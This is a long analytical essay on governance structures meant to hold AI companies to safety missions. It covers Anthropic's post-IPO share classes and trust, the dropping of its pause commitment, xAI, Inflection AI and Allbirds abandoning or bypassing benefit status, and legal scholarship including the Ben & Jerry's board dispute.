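The founders own far less of the company than they control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some stock options. Together they held about 1.7 billion shares, roughly an eighth of the company at the time of the listing. At the offer price of $83, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity, but the remaining fifth would be worth about $4 billion each. Unlike the trustees, they have a lot of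 money at stake in a decision to delay a product.

### Who fills the seven board seats

The founders' votes decide who fills three of the seven board seats. Class A shareholders can also vote on these seats, but the founders hold 50.1% of the vote. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, hold two of the three seats. Anthropic had not yet named the third director when Reuters saw a draft of the filing in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

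The third seat used to belong to the investors. Anthropic created it in 2023 to give them their own director, and Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital held it before the listing. The listing therefore shifted influence over the board from investors to founders, while the trust kept its four seats.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz cautioned that one of the trust's four seats is "trickier" than the others. Even partial founder influence over that seat would matter a great deal, because the trust needs all four for a majority.

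The trust has also been slow to fill all four of its board seats. In early October its directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), points out that the fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps, a software executive, resigned in May. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie on the board, so with that seat vacant, Amodei and two allies could defeat the trust's three directors.

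### Overruling the trust

Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees can still overrule the trust after the listing if they act together. Employees would vote with their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity. They lose these shares if they join a rival, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The employees with the most votes are therefore those who have pledged the most, and the prospect of higher profits may be less likely to persuade them.

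It is less clear whether the 2023 supermajority clause survives in its original form. loops found that the pre-listing charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. They could convert its Class T share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret on October 22. That day the Wall Street Journal criticised the lack of disclosure in an article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Four days later Anthropic published the trust and founder agreements with its filing.

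If a supermajority clause survives and counts votes in the ordinary way, the Class F share means that nobody could reach even a simple majority without the founders. The founders would need about 33% of the Class A votes to reach a two-thirds threshold, and about 70% to reach an 85% threshold. Investors could then use the clause, which once protected them from the trustees, only if the founders agreed.

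The founders also can't easily drop PBC status by themselves, because the board has to propose the change and the trust elects most of the board.

### When the founders leave

A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by resigning from Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The remaining members keep the full 50.1%, so each departure increases their influence.

The Class F share lasts as long as at least three founders or their successors remain. If fewer than three remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic then redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment. After that, Class A shareholders would control general votes and the trust would still choose most of the directors. Founders and employees could no longer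 jointly overrule the trust.

The trust's power would therefore be greatest once the founders are gone. But Anthropic expects AI to become extremely powerful within a few years, when most of the founders could easily still be there. The trust would probably have to work with them on the decisions Anthropic has described as the most important.

### A profitable model that may not be safe

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would earn billions of dollars, but its tests suggest the safeguards are inadequate. Dario Amodei could delay the release himself. Public shareholders could not outvote him, and Anthropic has warned them that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable products. Shareholders could sue the directors, but a PBC's directors have strong legal protection if they weigh the competing interests in good faith.

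The listing made it much easier to bring such a lawsuit, because it lowered the required stake from about $22 billion, at the offer price, to $2 million. The lower threshold also helps shareholders who think the company is taking too many risks.

If Amodei wanted to release the model anyway, four directors on a full board could order a delay and dismiss him if he refused. The trust's four directors have enough votes to do this, but if one of them sided with Amodei, the release would go ahead.

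The trustees could not order the delay. Anthropic told investors that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they can't dismiss the chief executive directly. They would have to remove a director who favoured the release, elect a replacement and hope that the new board acted before the model came out. The Wall Street Journal reported that the trust can block important decisions, but Anthropic's 2023 announcement mentioned only a right to advance notice, which would help the trustees act through their directors.

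Suppose the trust's directors order the delay and the founders object. The founders can't remove those directors with their 50.1%, so they would need the employees' help to overrule the trust. OpenAI's board had a stronger legal position in 2023, because nobody outside it could remove its members, but it still gave way within five days.

Anthropic's staff and suppliers could apply similar pressure. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, but many have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. A delay that lowered the share price could cost them a lot of money. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so a long delay might also make it harder for Anthropic to raise money.

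However, Anthropic could afford to wait for a while. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it received about $79 billion from the listing. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the purchases and leases it must pay for within a year at $69.8 billion. But its commitments total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. It can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing, so it could sustain a delay of a few months much more easily than one of several years.

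### What the trust has done so far

The trust appears never to have publicly opposed Anthropic's management. Trustees may have changed the company's plans in private, but none appears to have given an account like Kolter's testimony about the delays his committee requested at OpenAI.

| Power | Who holds it | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Electing directors | The trust | Yes, including Narasimhan in April 2026 |
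| Choosing new trustees | The trust | Yes, including Ben Bernanke in July 2026 |
| Advising on major AI risks | The trust | Anthropic says it does this, but has not published the advice |
| Removing a director | The trust | None known |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board | None known |
| Overruling the trust | Founders and employees together | None known |
| Withholding a product | Management, or the board | Yes, by management |

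Anthropic has given up some revenue for safety. In April 2026 it restricted Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations. It also told investors that it had chosen to use its computing power for research and safety instead of building image and video generators. That choice is weaker evidence, because a company with limited computing power also has commercial reasons to focus on its best products. Neither decision shows what happens when the trust and the managers disagree.

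The trustees' backgrounds have also changed since 2023. Bernanke is a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported in October that Christopher Stubbs, a physicist, had joined him, and that Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, was also a trustee. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Bernanke's experience of the 2008 financial crisis could be very useful in an emergency, but Christiano had spent his career on the problem that worried Anthropic's founders most.

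### The dropped commitment to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. The third version, which replaced the existing policy in February 2026, dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. Anthropic does not appear to have ever paused training under the old promise.

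Earlier versions of the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees could give their opinion but had no veto. Neither they nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly what that opinion was. The trust also seems to have lacked a working majority on the board at the time. Narasimhan joined only in April, so at most three of the trust's directors were on the board in February. All four of its seats were filled for only a few weeks before Kreps resigned.

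Anthropic's main argument was that if it stopped and its rivals carried on, the most advanced models would come from companies that might be less careful. It had made a similar argument when it announced the trust, saying that its safety research depended on building frontier models and that it could influence other companies only if it remained a serious competitor.

Amodei still favours slowing down if others do too. In his September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it for safety research. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) describes the essay as an appeal to the whole industry. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic made clear in its stock market filing that it would not slow down alone.

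The argument is partly reasonable, because a pause by one company might gain the world very little time. But Anthropic's rivals were already competing hard when it made the promise, and pausing was bound to hurt the company most when they were close behind. If competition is a good enough reason to drop the promise, then the promise could hardly have held in the situation Anthropic wrote it for. A narrower promise, such as one to pause for a fixed period while asking rivals and governments to do the same, might have survived.

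### The critics' case

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, listed the February change among several reasons to doubt Anthropic. Mowshowitz reproduced his list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also accused Anthropic of being the first company to supplement its main policy with a weaker safety framework that set no binding rules for models used only inside the company. Critics later made a similar complaint about OpenAI. Calvin objected, too, to a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress that would have replaced significant parts of state AI law with federal rules.

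Amodei replied with his own list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political support. It had delayed Mythos, clashed with the Pentagon, supported export controls and refused to sell to companies based in China. It had also supported California's SB 53 and contributed 5% of its stock to a fund for the public benefit. Mowshowitz accepted that these decisions had hurt Anthropic, but thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced it to act as it did.

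A much larger group joined the criticism on November 18, the day Anthropic set the price of its shares. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web, the organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

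Anthropic's own documents support the accusation of racing. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and a warning that Anthropic will fall behind its rivals if it fails. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had accelerated fits that reading. But the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they would probably disagree on what Anthropic should do instead. The statement also doesn't show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, most of which never promised to pause.

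On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He did not say which test results would lead to a delay, or who apart from management would judge them. The trust could ask its directors to put such conditions in writing and to require a board vote before Anthropic changes them. The trust does not appear to have done so publicly.

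## xAI, Inflection AI and Allbirds: how commitments were dropped or bypassed

Anthropic publicly dropped its promise to pause and explained why. Elon Musk's xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation so quietly that journalists and law professors still described it as one a year later. Inflection AI, the maker of a chatbot called Pi, lost nearly all its staff to Microsoft in 2024, and its charter did not transfer with them. Allbirds, a shoe company that had decided to move into AI computing, asked its shareholders in June 2026 to end its public benefit corporation (PBC) status, and they approved the change by a ratio of nearly 1,000 votes to one.

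### xAI: a status that few people saw disappear

Musk set up xAI in Nevada on March 9, 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), an extract from the state's business register. Its status as a benefit corporation became widely known around the end of that year, when Peterson reported it for The Information in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*. xAI's stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada law sets that purpose for every benefit corporation, so it didn't commit xAI to anything specific about AI.

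The state's rules, in the Nevada Legislature's *Benefit Corporations* chapter, differ from Delaware's in several ways:

| Subject | Nevada | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A general benefit to society and the environment, plus any specific benefit the company names | At least one specific benefit |
| Reporting | A public report every year, using an outside standard | A statement to shareholders every two years |
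| Ending the status | Two thirds of the votes in every class of shares, including classes that normally have no vote | Usually a simple majority |
| Who can sue | The company, any director, a holder of 2% of a class, some owners of a parent company, and anyone the company's own rules authorise | Shareholders with 2%, or $2 million of stock in a listed company if that is less |

xAI's own board writes the report assessing the company. The board must use a standard developed by an independent organisation, but nobody has to audit the result. The Decoder incorrectly wrote that an outsider would have to assess xAI every year.

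Nevada's rules are still stricter than Delaware's in most respects. A Nevada director who loses a vote can go to court over the mission, which a mission director at Luthien could not do under Delaware law. A company can also give that right to a charity or an ethics board by naming that body in its articles of incorporation (Nevada's term for a charter). Plaintiffs can't collect damages for a company's failure to create a public benefit, but they may recover their legal costs.

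xAI had dropped its status as a benefit corporation by May 2024, little more than a year after Musk founded the company, apparently without announcing the change. In late 2024, a law firm writing on Mondaq questioned whether investors in xAI's latest funding round had overlooked the risks of backing a benefit corporation. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) analysed xAI's benefit status as a current feature of the company, and in May 2025 Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen this form.

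Holders of slightly more than a third of any class of shares could have blocked the change. xAI has not disclosed how its shareholders voted, and none is known to have objected. According to Fan and Nguyen, no other director could sue because Musk was the only one. The public had no vote and, for a year, little chance of learning that shareholders had voted.

Dropping the status did xAI no visible harm. In the same month, the company announced that it had raised $6 billion at a valuation of $24 billion, and by November it was valued at $50 billion. The change may even have saved it some embarrassment, because if its financial year ends in December, its first public self-assessment was due around the end of April 2024, at about the time it dropped the status. Musk sued OpenAI that same year, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission.

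### Inflection AI: the staff left and the charter stayed

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection AI in March 2022 as a public benefit corporation. It aimed to create a "personal AI for everyone", and designed its chatbot, Pi, to be a supportive companion as well as a source of information. On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues. Nearly all of Inflection's employees, who numbered about 70, moved to Microsoft.

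The fullest public account of the deal is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. It describes four agreements that accompanied the job offers:

- Microsoft received a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, so Inflection could go on using it and license it to others.
- Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims against Microsoft over the hiring.
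- Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend it.
- Some of the departing staff would give Inflection technical support for a transition period.

The published decision leaves out the sums. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) put the total at $650 million, and Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* reported a split of $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the promise not to sue. Hu and Varghese's *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* reported that Inflection used the licence fee to pay some investors 1.5 times what they had put in.

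#### Why the charter did not follow them

Microsoft told the CMA that it had not wanted to buy Inflection outright because it already had its own chatbot and had no use for Pi's users or brand. The CMA found that the staff were the core of the business, and that with the licence they could carry on Inflection's plans for consumer products inside Microsoft. Inflection's legal duty to balance those plans against a public benefit could not move with them.

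A company's charter governs how its directors run it. It does not bind engineers who resign, or their new employer, which never agreed to it. The company owns its software and patents and can attach conditions when it licenses them, but engineers take most of what they know about building a model with them when they leave. The law protects trade secrets, but that protection is hard to enforce. California, where Inflection was based, also does not enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor.

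The Delaware Code's *Sale, lease or exchange of assets* section gives shareholders a vote before a company disposes of substantially all its property. Inflection's deal transferred most of what made the company valuable, but it may not have needed a vote because employees are not property and Inflection still owned the software it licensed.

Inflection's directors had to consider its public benefit when they signed the licence and the waiver. Hoffman sat on the boards of both companies, so a court might not have treated him as disinterested if he took part. Shareholders with 2% of the stock could have sued over how the directors balanced the public benefit against other interests, but investors who were about to make a profit had little reason to sue, and none appears to have done so. The CMA investigated the deal, treated it as a merger and cleared it in September 2024, because Inflection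 had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The CMA's task was to protect competition, so it did not consider the public benefit in Inflection's charter.

Inflection continued under a new chief executive and began selling AI to businesses. In August 2024 it announced a limit on how much people could use Pi. The company and its investors had received a good price, but users who had relied on a personal AI bore most of the loss. Google's later deal with Hume AI followed much the same pattern.

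### Allbirds: two thirds of the votes

Allbirds made wool trainers and was once worth $4 billion. Its charter named environmental conservation as its public benefit. By early 2026 the shoe business was losing money, and the company agreed to sell it, along with the Allbirds name, for $39 million. On April 15, two weeks after news of the sale, the company announced that it would rent out computing power for AI and call itself NewBird AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the share price rose by more than 700%.

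Allbirds' *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders on May 8, said the new business would be "less focused" on environmental conservation. One passage described the proposed charter amendment as removing references to that purpose, but the amendment also ended Allbirds' PBC status. Allbirds could have kept the status and named a different benefit, such as running its computers on clean power, because Delaware lets a company choose almost any positive effect on people or communities.

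The board backed the amendment unanimously. Until it passed, the directors still had to weigh the environment in their decisions. They justified the change by citing the new strategy and the possible effect of PBC status on financing and future deals. They did not estimate how the change might affect the environment, although data centres use a lot of electricity.

The financing also does not seem to have depended on the amendment. A lender had agreed to provide up to $50 million, but could choose whether to lend most of it. The next $2 million required shareholders to approve the issue of new shares, which was a separate proposal. Shareholders could have approved the sale and the financing while rejecting the charter amendment. By then Allbirds had already bought its first AI servers and leased them to a customer for three years.

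#### How the vote worked

The amendment needed two thirds of all the votes that shareholders could cast, a higher threshold than Delaware law sets. But Allbirds' Class B shares, meant to keep control with the founders and other early shareholders, carried ten votes each, while Class A shares carried one.

| Class | Shares | Votes | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,220,796 | 6,220,796 | 19.7% |
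| B | 2,540,381 | 25,403,810 | 80.3% |

The Class B holders owned 29% of the company and could meet the two-thirds threshold without any Class A votes. Allbirds' *Form 8-K* (2026) reports that the June 3 meeting produced 26,898,660 votes for the amendment, 28,038 against and 8,315 abstentions. About 85% of all possible votes were in favour. If all the Class B shares were voted for the amendment, only about 24% of the Class A shares were too, and nearly all the rest were not voted.

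Shareholders who disliked the change could not demand that the company buy them out at a fair price, but they could sell on the stock market, where the AI plan had just made their shares far more valuable. No lawsuit over the amendment appears to have followed, and ending the status seems to have required little more than paperwork. Allbirds' environmental purpose had been a selling point for wool shoes, which it no longer sold. This makes Allbirds a weaker example of a broken promise than xAI, whose business had not changed. But AI companies change direction often, and a mission written around one product may be abandoned when the company drops that product.

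### Higher voting thresholds

The simplest remedy is to make a commitment harder to vote away. Until 2020, Delaware required a two-thirds shareholder vote to adopt or drop public benefit corporation status. Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) explains that the state lowered the threshold for both. Almost all the other states with benefit corporation laws had the same two-thirds rule at the time, according to Goodwin.

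A two-thirds rule did not preserve benefit corporation status at xAI or Allbirds. Such a rule protects a mission only if those who want to drop the mission hold less than two-thirds of the votes, and at Allbirds one class of shares held 80%. Counting each class separately, as Nevada does, would have given more protection. The amendment would then have needed about 4.1 million Class A votes and, assuming all Class B shares were in favour, it got about 1.5 million. Allbirds would have had to persuade many more small shareholders to vote, and might well have succeeded, since the AI plan had made them money.

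The threshold must also cover the other ways a company can abandon its purpose. Nevada applies its two-thirds rule to mergers, conversions and sales of substantially all a company's property, which closes the kind of gap The Trade Desk used. But even Nevada's rule doesn't cover a non-exclusive licence combined with mass hiring. A very high threshold can also trap a company in a purpose that no longer makes sense, as would have happened to Allbirds if a few indifferent shareholders could have blocked any change.

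### A veto for someone who gains nothing

Shareholders vote on whether to keep a limit on their own profits, so a second remedy is to give that decision to a body that wouldn't profit from removing the limit. A charity or trust could hold a special share, and the company would need the holder's consent before dropping PBC status, merging or selling its main assets. At Allbirds, such a body could have accepted the end of the shoe business but insisted on a new public benefit for the computing business.

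The holder must have nothing to gain. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, received a large shareholding in the deal that ended the profit cap. The holder must also stay competent and informed. Fan and Nguyen warn that frequent changes of trustees at Anthropic could erode the trust's institutional knowledge and leave it with an elaborate structure that achieves little. Because the trustees can't overturn a decision, they also expect them to rely on informal influence. A direct veto over a short list of decisions would avoid that reliance, but not the loss of knowledge when trustees change.

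Fan and Nguyen go further and propose changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. Shareholders couldn't vote to remove it. But at xAI, Musk would have been the committee's only member, so the law would also need to require independent members.

### Terms that take effect when people leave

A veto over a sale of the company would not have helped at Inflection, because Microsoft did not buy it. A charter could instead set a trigger, such as a third of the technical staff leaving for one employer within six months. After that, the company would need the consent of the body that guards the mission to license its technology to that employer or give up claims against it.

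Microsoft could still have hired Inflection's staff without the licence and the waiver, but it was willing to pay $650 million for them, so a guardian able to withhold them would have had considerable leverage. The guardian could have asked Microsoft, for example, to keep Pi available to its users or to apply Inflection's safety rules to products based on the licensed models.

The guardian's leverage is limited because much of the money in such a deal never passes through the company. A source told Fast Company Middle East that the deal was probably worth more than $1 billion once pay was included. At least $350 million would then have gone to the people who moved, and no clause in Inflection's charter could have controlled that money. If the guardian asked for too much, a buyer could forgo the licence, offer the staff higher salaries and rebuild the technology. The CMA thought that hiring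 a team with the right knowledge could amount to acquiring a business, even without any other assets.

A company can also penalise staff for leaving. Anthropic's employees lose their Class E shares if they join a rival, but those shares carry only votes, so they lose no money. Taking back ordinary shares would be a much stronger deterrent. But it would also revive the threat that OpenAI once used to keep former employees quiet, and it would punish people who left because they thought the company had already abandoned its mission.

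## Legal scholarship and company ratings: what they say about self-restraint

Several remedies for dropped commitments would give a veto to people who earn nothing from the company's profits. Legal scholars disagree about how they would use it. Weiss expects them to have too little leverage and expertise to make much difference. Two Harvard researchers warn that they may also do too much, harming investors and their own cause. Their main evidence comes from Ben & Jerry's, where an independent board guarded the ice cream maker's social mission for 25 years.

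### Guardians with too little leverage

Weiss calls these outsiders "Alignment Stewards", and argues that an investor who can shut the company down can exploit their good intentions by threatening to do so. Only directors determined to reduce risk whatever the consequences could resist this threat, and Weiss thinks such directors would harm society too.

Stewards look better in his example of a safety feature worth 10 to society than in his conclusion. The example compares stewards who face an investor's threat to close the company with stewards who don't. The table adds a board that releases the product without the feature, as the investor wants. This added case assumes the product makes money.

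| Product's value to society without the feature | Result with an obedient board | Result with stewards under pressure | Result with stewards free of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −15 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Stewards under pressure lose the benefit of the safety feature but never release a harmful product. Founders who set up these structures mostly fear harmful products, so even weak stewards could be worth having.

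That defence depends on stewards being able to recognise a harmful product. Weiss points out that unsafe decisions can come from honest mistakes as well as from greed, and that outsiders usually know less about the technology than the founders. He mentions the option of professional stewards who would serve several startups and spread the cost of their expertise. They would probably be better informed, but they might hesitate to upset a client, as paid evaluators might.

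Investors may also get around a profit cap, as Weiss argues, but a cap has a second purpose, deciding who gets the money if a company becomes extraordinarily profitable. OpenAI's cap would have sent the excess to its nonprofit even if it had never changed an investor's behaviour.

His last objection is that investors may pass over an ordinary startup that asks them to accept an unusual structure, even though OpenAI and Anthropic could attract money with theirs. A study he cites counted 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs) from 2013 to 2019, against about 50,000 venture capital investments overall. The gap could mean that investors avoid PBCs, or just that few founders choose the form. Apollo Research turned down some of the money it was offered when it became a PBC, but it is a well-known safety organisation and so isn't an ordinary startup either.

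Weiss thinks two companies are too small a sample to generalise from, so he argues from theory. He argues persuasively that a board seat alone guarantees little, but his claim that the governance structures' drawbacks outweigh their benefits is less persuasive, because nobody has measured either.

### Employees and suppliers who own shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why companies abandon good intentions. Suppose a bidder offers a shareholder $100 more than her shares are worth and plans to raise profits by polluting. She would pay $1,000 to prevent the pollution, but her decision has only a one-in-1,000 chance of settling the outcome. Refusing is therefore worth about $1 to her, compared with $100 for selling, so she sells. Boards that want to keep control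 anticipate such bids and drop costly commitments themselves.

The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. *Amoral Drift* argues that this remedy overlooks "superstakeholders", the people and companies that a startup depends on and that also share in its future profits. They include employees paid in shares and the large technology companies that supply computing power. The paper's main example is Microsoft and OpenAI's staff, who together forced Altman's return in 2023. It concludes that a company has to deal with everyone it pays in equity, not just its traditional investors.

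This fits OpenAI in 2023 better than it fits Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic justified dropping its promise to pause by pointing to rivals, and those rivals would have been just as threatening if it had paid its staff only in cash. Employees with shares don't always put profit first, as Kokotajlo showed by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Still, a company that wants its staff to support a costly delay would be wise to find out beforehand how much it would cost them.

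### Ben & Jerry's: two quiet decades and a public fight

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the eleven-seat board that Unilever and Ben & Jerry's agreed on when Unilever bought the company in 2000. Nine independent directors chose their own successors, and nobody could remove one unless a majority of the nine asked for it. They had primary responsibility for the social mission and could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably thought would damage the brand. Unilever filled the other two seats, appointed the chief executive, and controlled finances and operations.

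For twenty years the two sides kept their disagreements private. The independent directors say that in 2008 they stopped the chief executive from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, because that would have devastated the local economy. If their account is right, the arrangement changed at least one expensive decision.

The public conflict began in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract after it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a sentence saying the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The independent directors had not approved that sentence and publicly accused Unilever of breaking the merger agreement. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law did not let a company sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements,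 so leaving the territories would have meant leaving Israel too.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Unilever also faced lawsuits in both countries and criticism from senators and investors. Its market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement. But the company had also published disappointing results, with rising commodity costs, so the boycott can't explain the whole fall.

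In June 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had tried to end those sales, and their attempt helped to make them permanent. They sued, and in a settlement that December Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. The two sides then disputed which groups should get the money, and an arbitrator found that Unilever had acted reasonably in rejecting the first choices.

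#### How the independent directors lost their seats

The directors sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked their statements about Gaza and withheld money it owed. Unilever denied censoring them. In June 2025, after a dispute over an audit, it stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that had been receiving about $5 million a year. Greenfield left the company that September.

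Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years of service, counting years already served. This disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the two company appointees on the board.

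The Ben & Jerry's Foundation won permission in March 2026 to join the lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The foundation's president accused Magnum of using the governance structure as a weapon, and Magnum replied that its changes followed the merger agreement (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*).

On August 21, a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed seven of the ten claims in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever, and part of an eighth. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), his main reason was that the merger agreement did not give the independent directors or the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, and the claims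 over missed payments continue.

Days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen argued that the company had appointed the directors improperly (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). In October, Cohen and Greenfield were exploring a plan to separate the company from Magnum and give employees shares in it. Magnum said the brand was not for sale (Mint, *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*).

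The company still speaks out on politics. It told Food Processing that it had recently criticised the Trump administration over postal voting and promoted a new flavour with the slogan "Fudge Fascism" (*While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*, 2026). Cohen says it avoids the criticism that matters. Either way, the old board no longer has a say in which causes the company supports.

### Can guardians do too much?

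Fried and Reiter call directors like these "self-appointed mission guardians". Most critics expect guardians to give in to investors, but Fried and Reiter think guardians may also cause "double trouble", harming investors and defeating their own mission. They count only three companies that have combined outside investors with guardians whose mission could sharply conflict with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Novo Nordisk because its foundation needs the company's profits to pay for its charitable work.

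Fried and Reiter think the OpenAI directors did damage in two ways when they tried to remove Altman, because the attempt nearly destroyed the investors' stake and many of the most safety-minded researchers later left. They prefer an arrangement that lets a large majority of investors remove the guardians, as Anthropic's did when they wrote. They expect investors to hold back when humanity is really in danger, partly for fear of public criticism. But the investors would decide whether the danger was real, and they would lose money by admitting it.

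Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The paper does acknowledge, however, that the Ben & Jerry's arrangement worked tolerably for two decades.

Fried and Reiter argue that a boycott was outside the directors' mandate, because the merger documents described a nonpartisan mission focused on matters such as sustainability, charity and farming. If they are right, the trouble came partly from a vague mandate, and a more precise one might have prevented it without giving investors the power to dismiss anyone.

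Ben & Jerry's directors had tried to impose a policy that depended on Unilever's cooperation, since Unilever controlled the chief executive and most of the business. A committee that can stop an AI model's release has a simpler task, because the company only has to hold the model back. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee says it has obtained delays without a public dispute. The Ben & Jerry's case is therefore good evidence against giving an oversight body a broad mission and partial control, but weaker evidence against giving it a narrow veto.

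### Protecting guardians from dismissal

One proposal would give mission guardians the job security that officials at independent government agencies have traditionally had. Congress gave the governors of the US Federal Reserve 14-year terms and allowed presidents to remove them only for cause, so that they could raise interest rates when it was unpopular. An AI company could appoint guardians for long, staggered terms and let them be removed only for serious misconduct.

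Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms. *Amoral Drift* cites research suggesting that foundation-owned companies do well when the foundation's directors feel like owners, and says people with one-year terms are unlikely to feel that way. Longer terms would also give trustees time to learn the technology.

The independent directors at Ben & Jerry's had stronger protection than this on paper, since only their own colleagues could ask for their removal. Magnum got around it by changing who was eligible to serve. A company that copies the agencies' rules would therefore need to stop its owners from changing term limits, codes of conduct or the size of the board without the guardians' consent. The guardians would also need an explicit right to sue over their own removal, which the judge found missing from the merger agreement.

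Fried and Reiter would object that guardians with secure positions are also harder to remove when they are wrong. Agency officials work under laws that elected politicians can change, while a company's guardians may answer to nobody. Fixed terms without reappointment might be a reasonable compromise, because they would protect guardians from retaliation but ensure that incompetent ones eventually leave.

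### A safety committee that the law requires

Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a safety committee because they think the structures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI created conflicts of their own. They also ask whether companies that write grand public aims into their governance neglect the ordinary work of running a board.

A legal requirement would have a clear advantage over voluntary commitments because it would cover every company. Fried and Reiter point out that if only one or two companies have guardians, their competitors will rush to take any profitable opportunity the guardians reject. If every company had a safety committee, a company that delayed a product would be less likely to lose out to a rival with nobody to object.

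But the advantage depends on the law applying to every competitor. Companies can choose which American state's corporate law governs them. xAI chose Nevada, and The Trade Desk moved there from Delaware, so a requirement in Delaware alone would be fairly easy to avoid. Even a federal law would not bind foreign developers.

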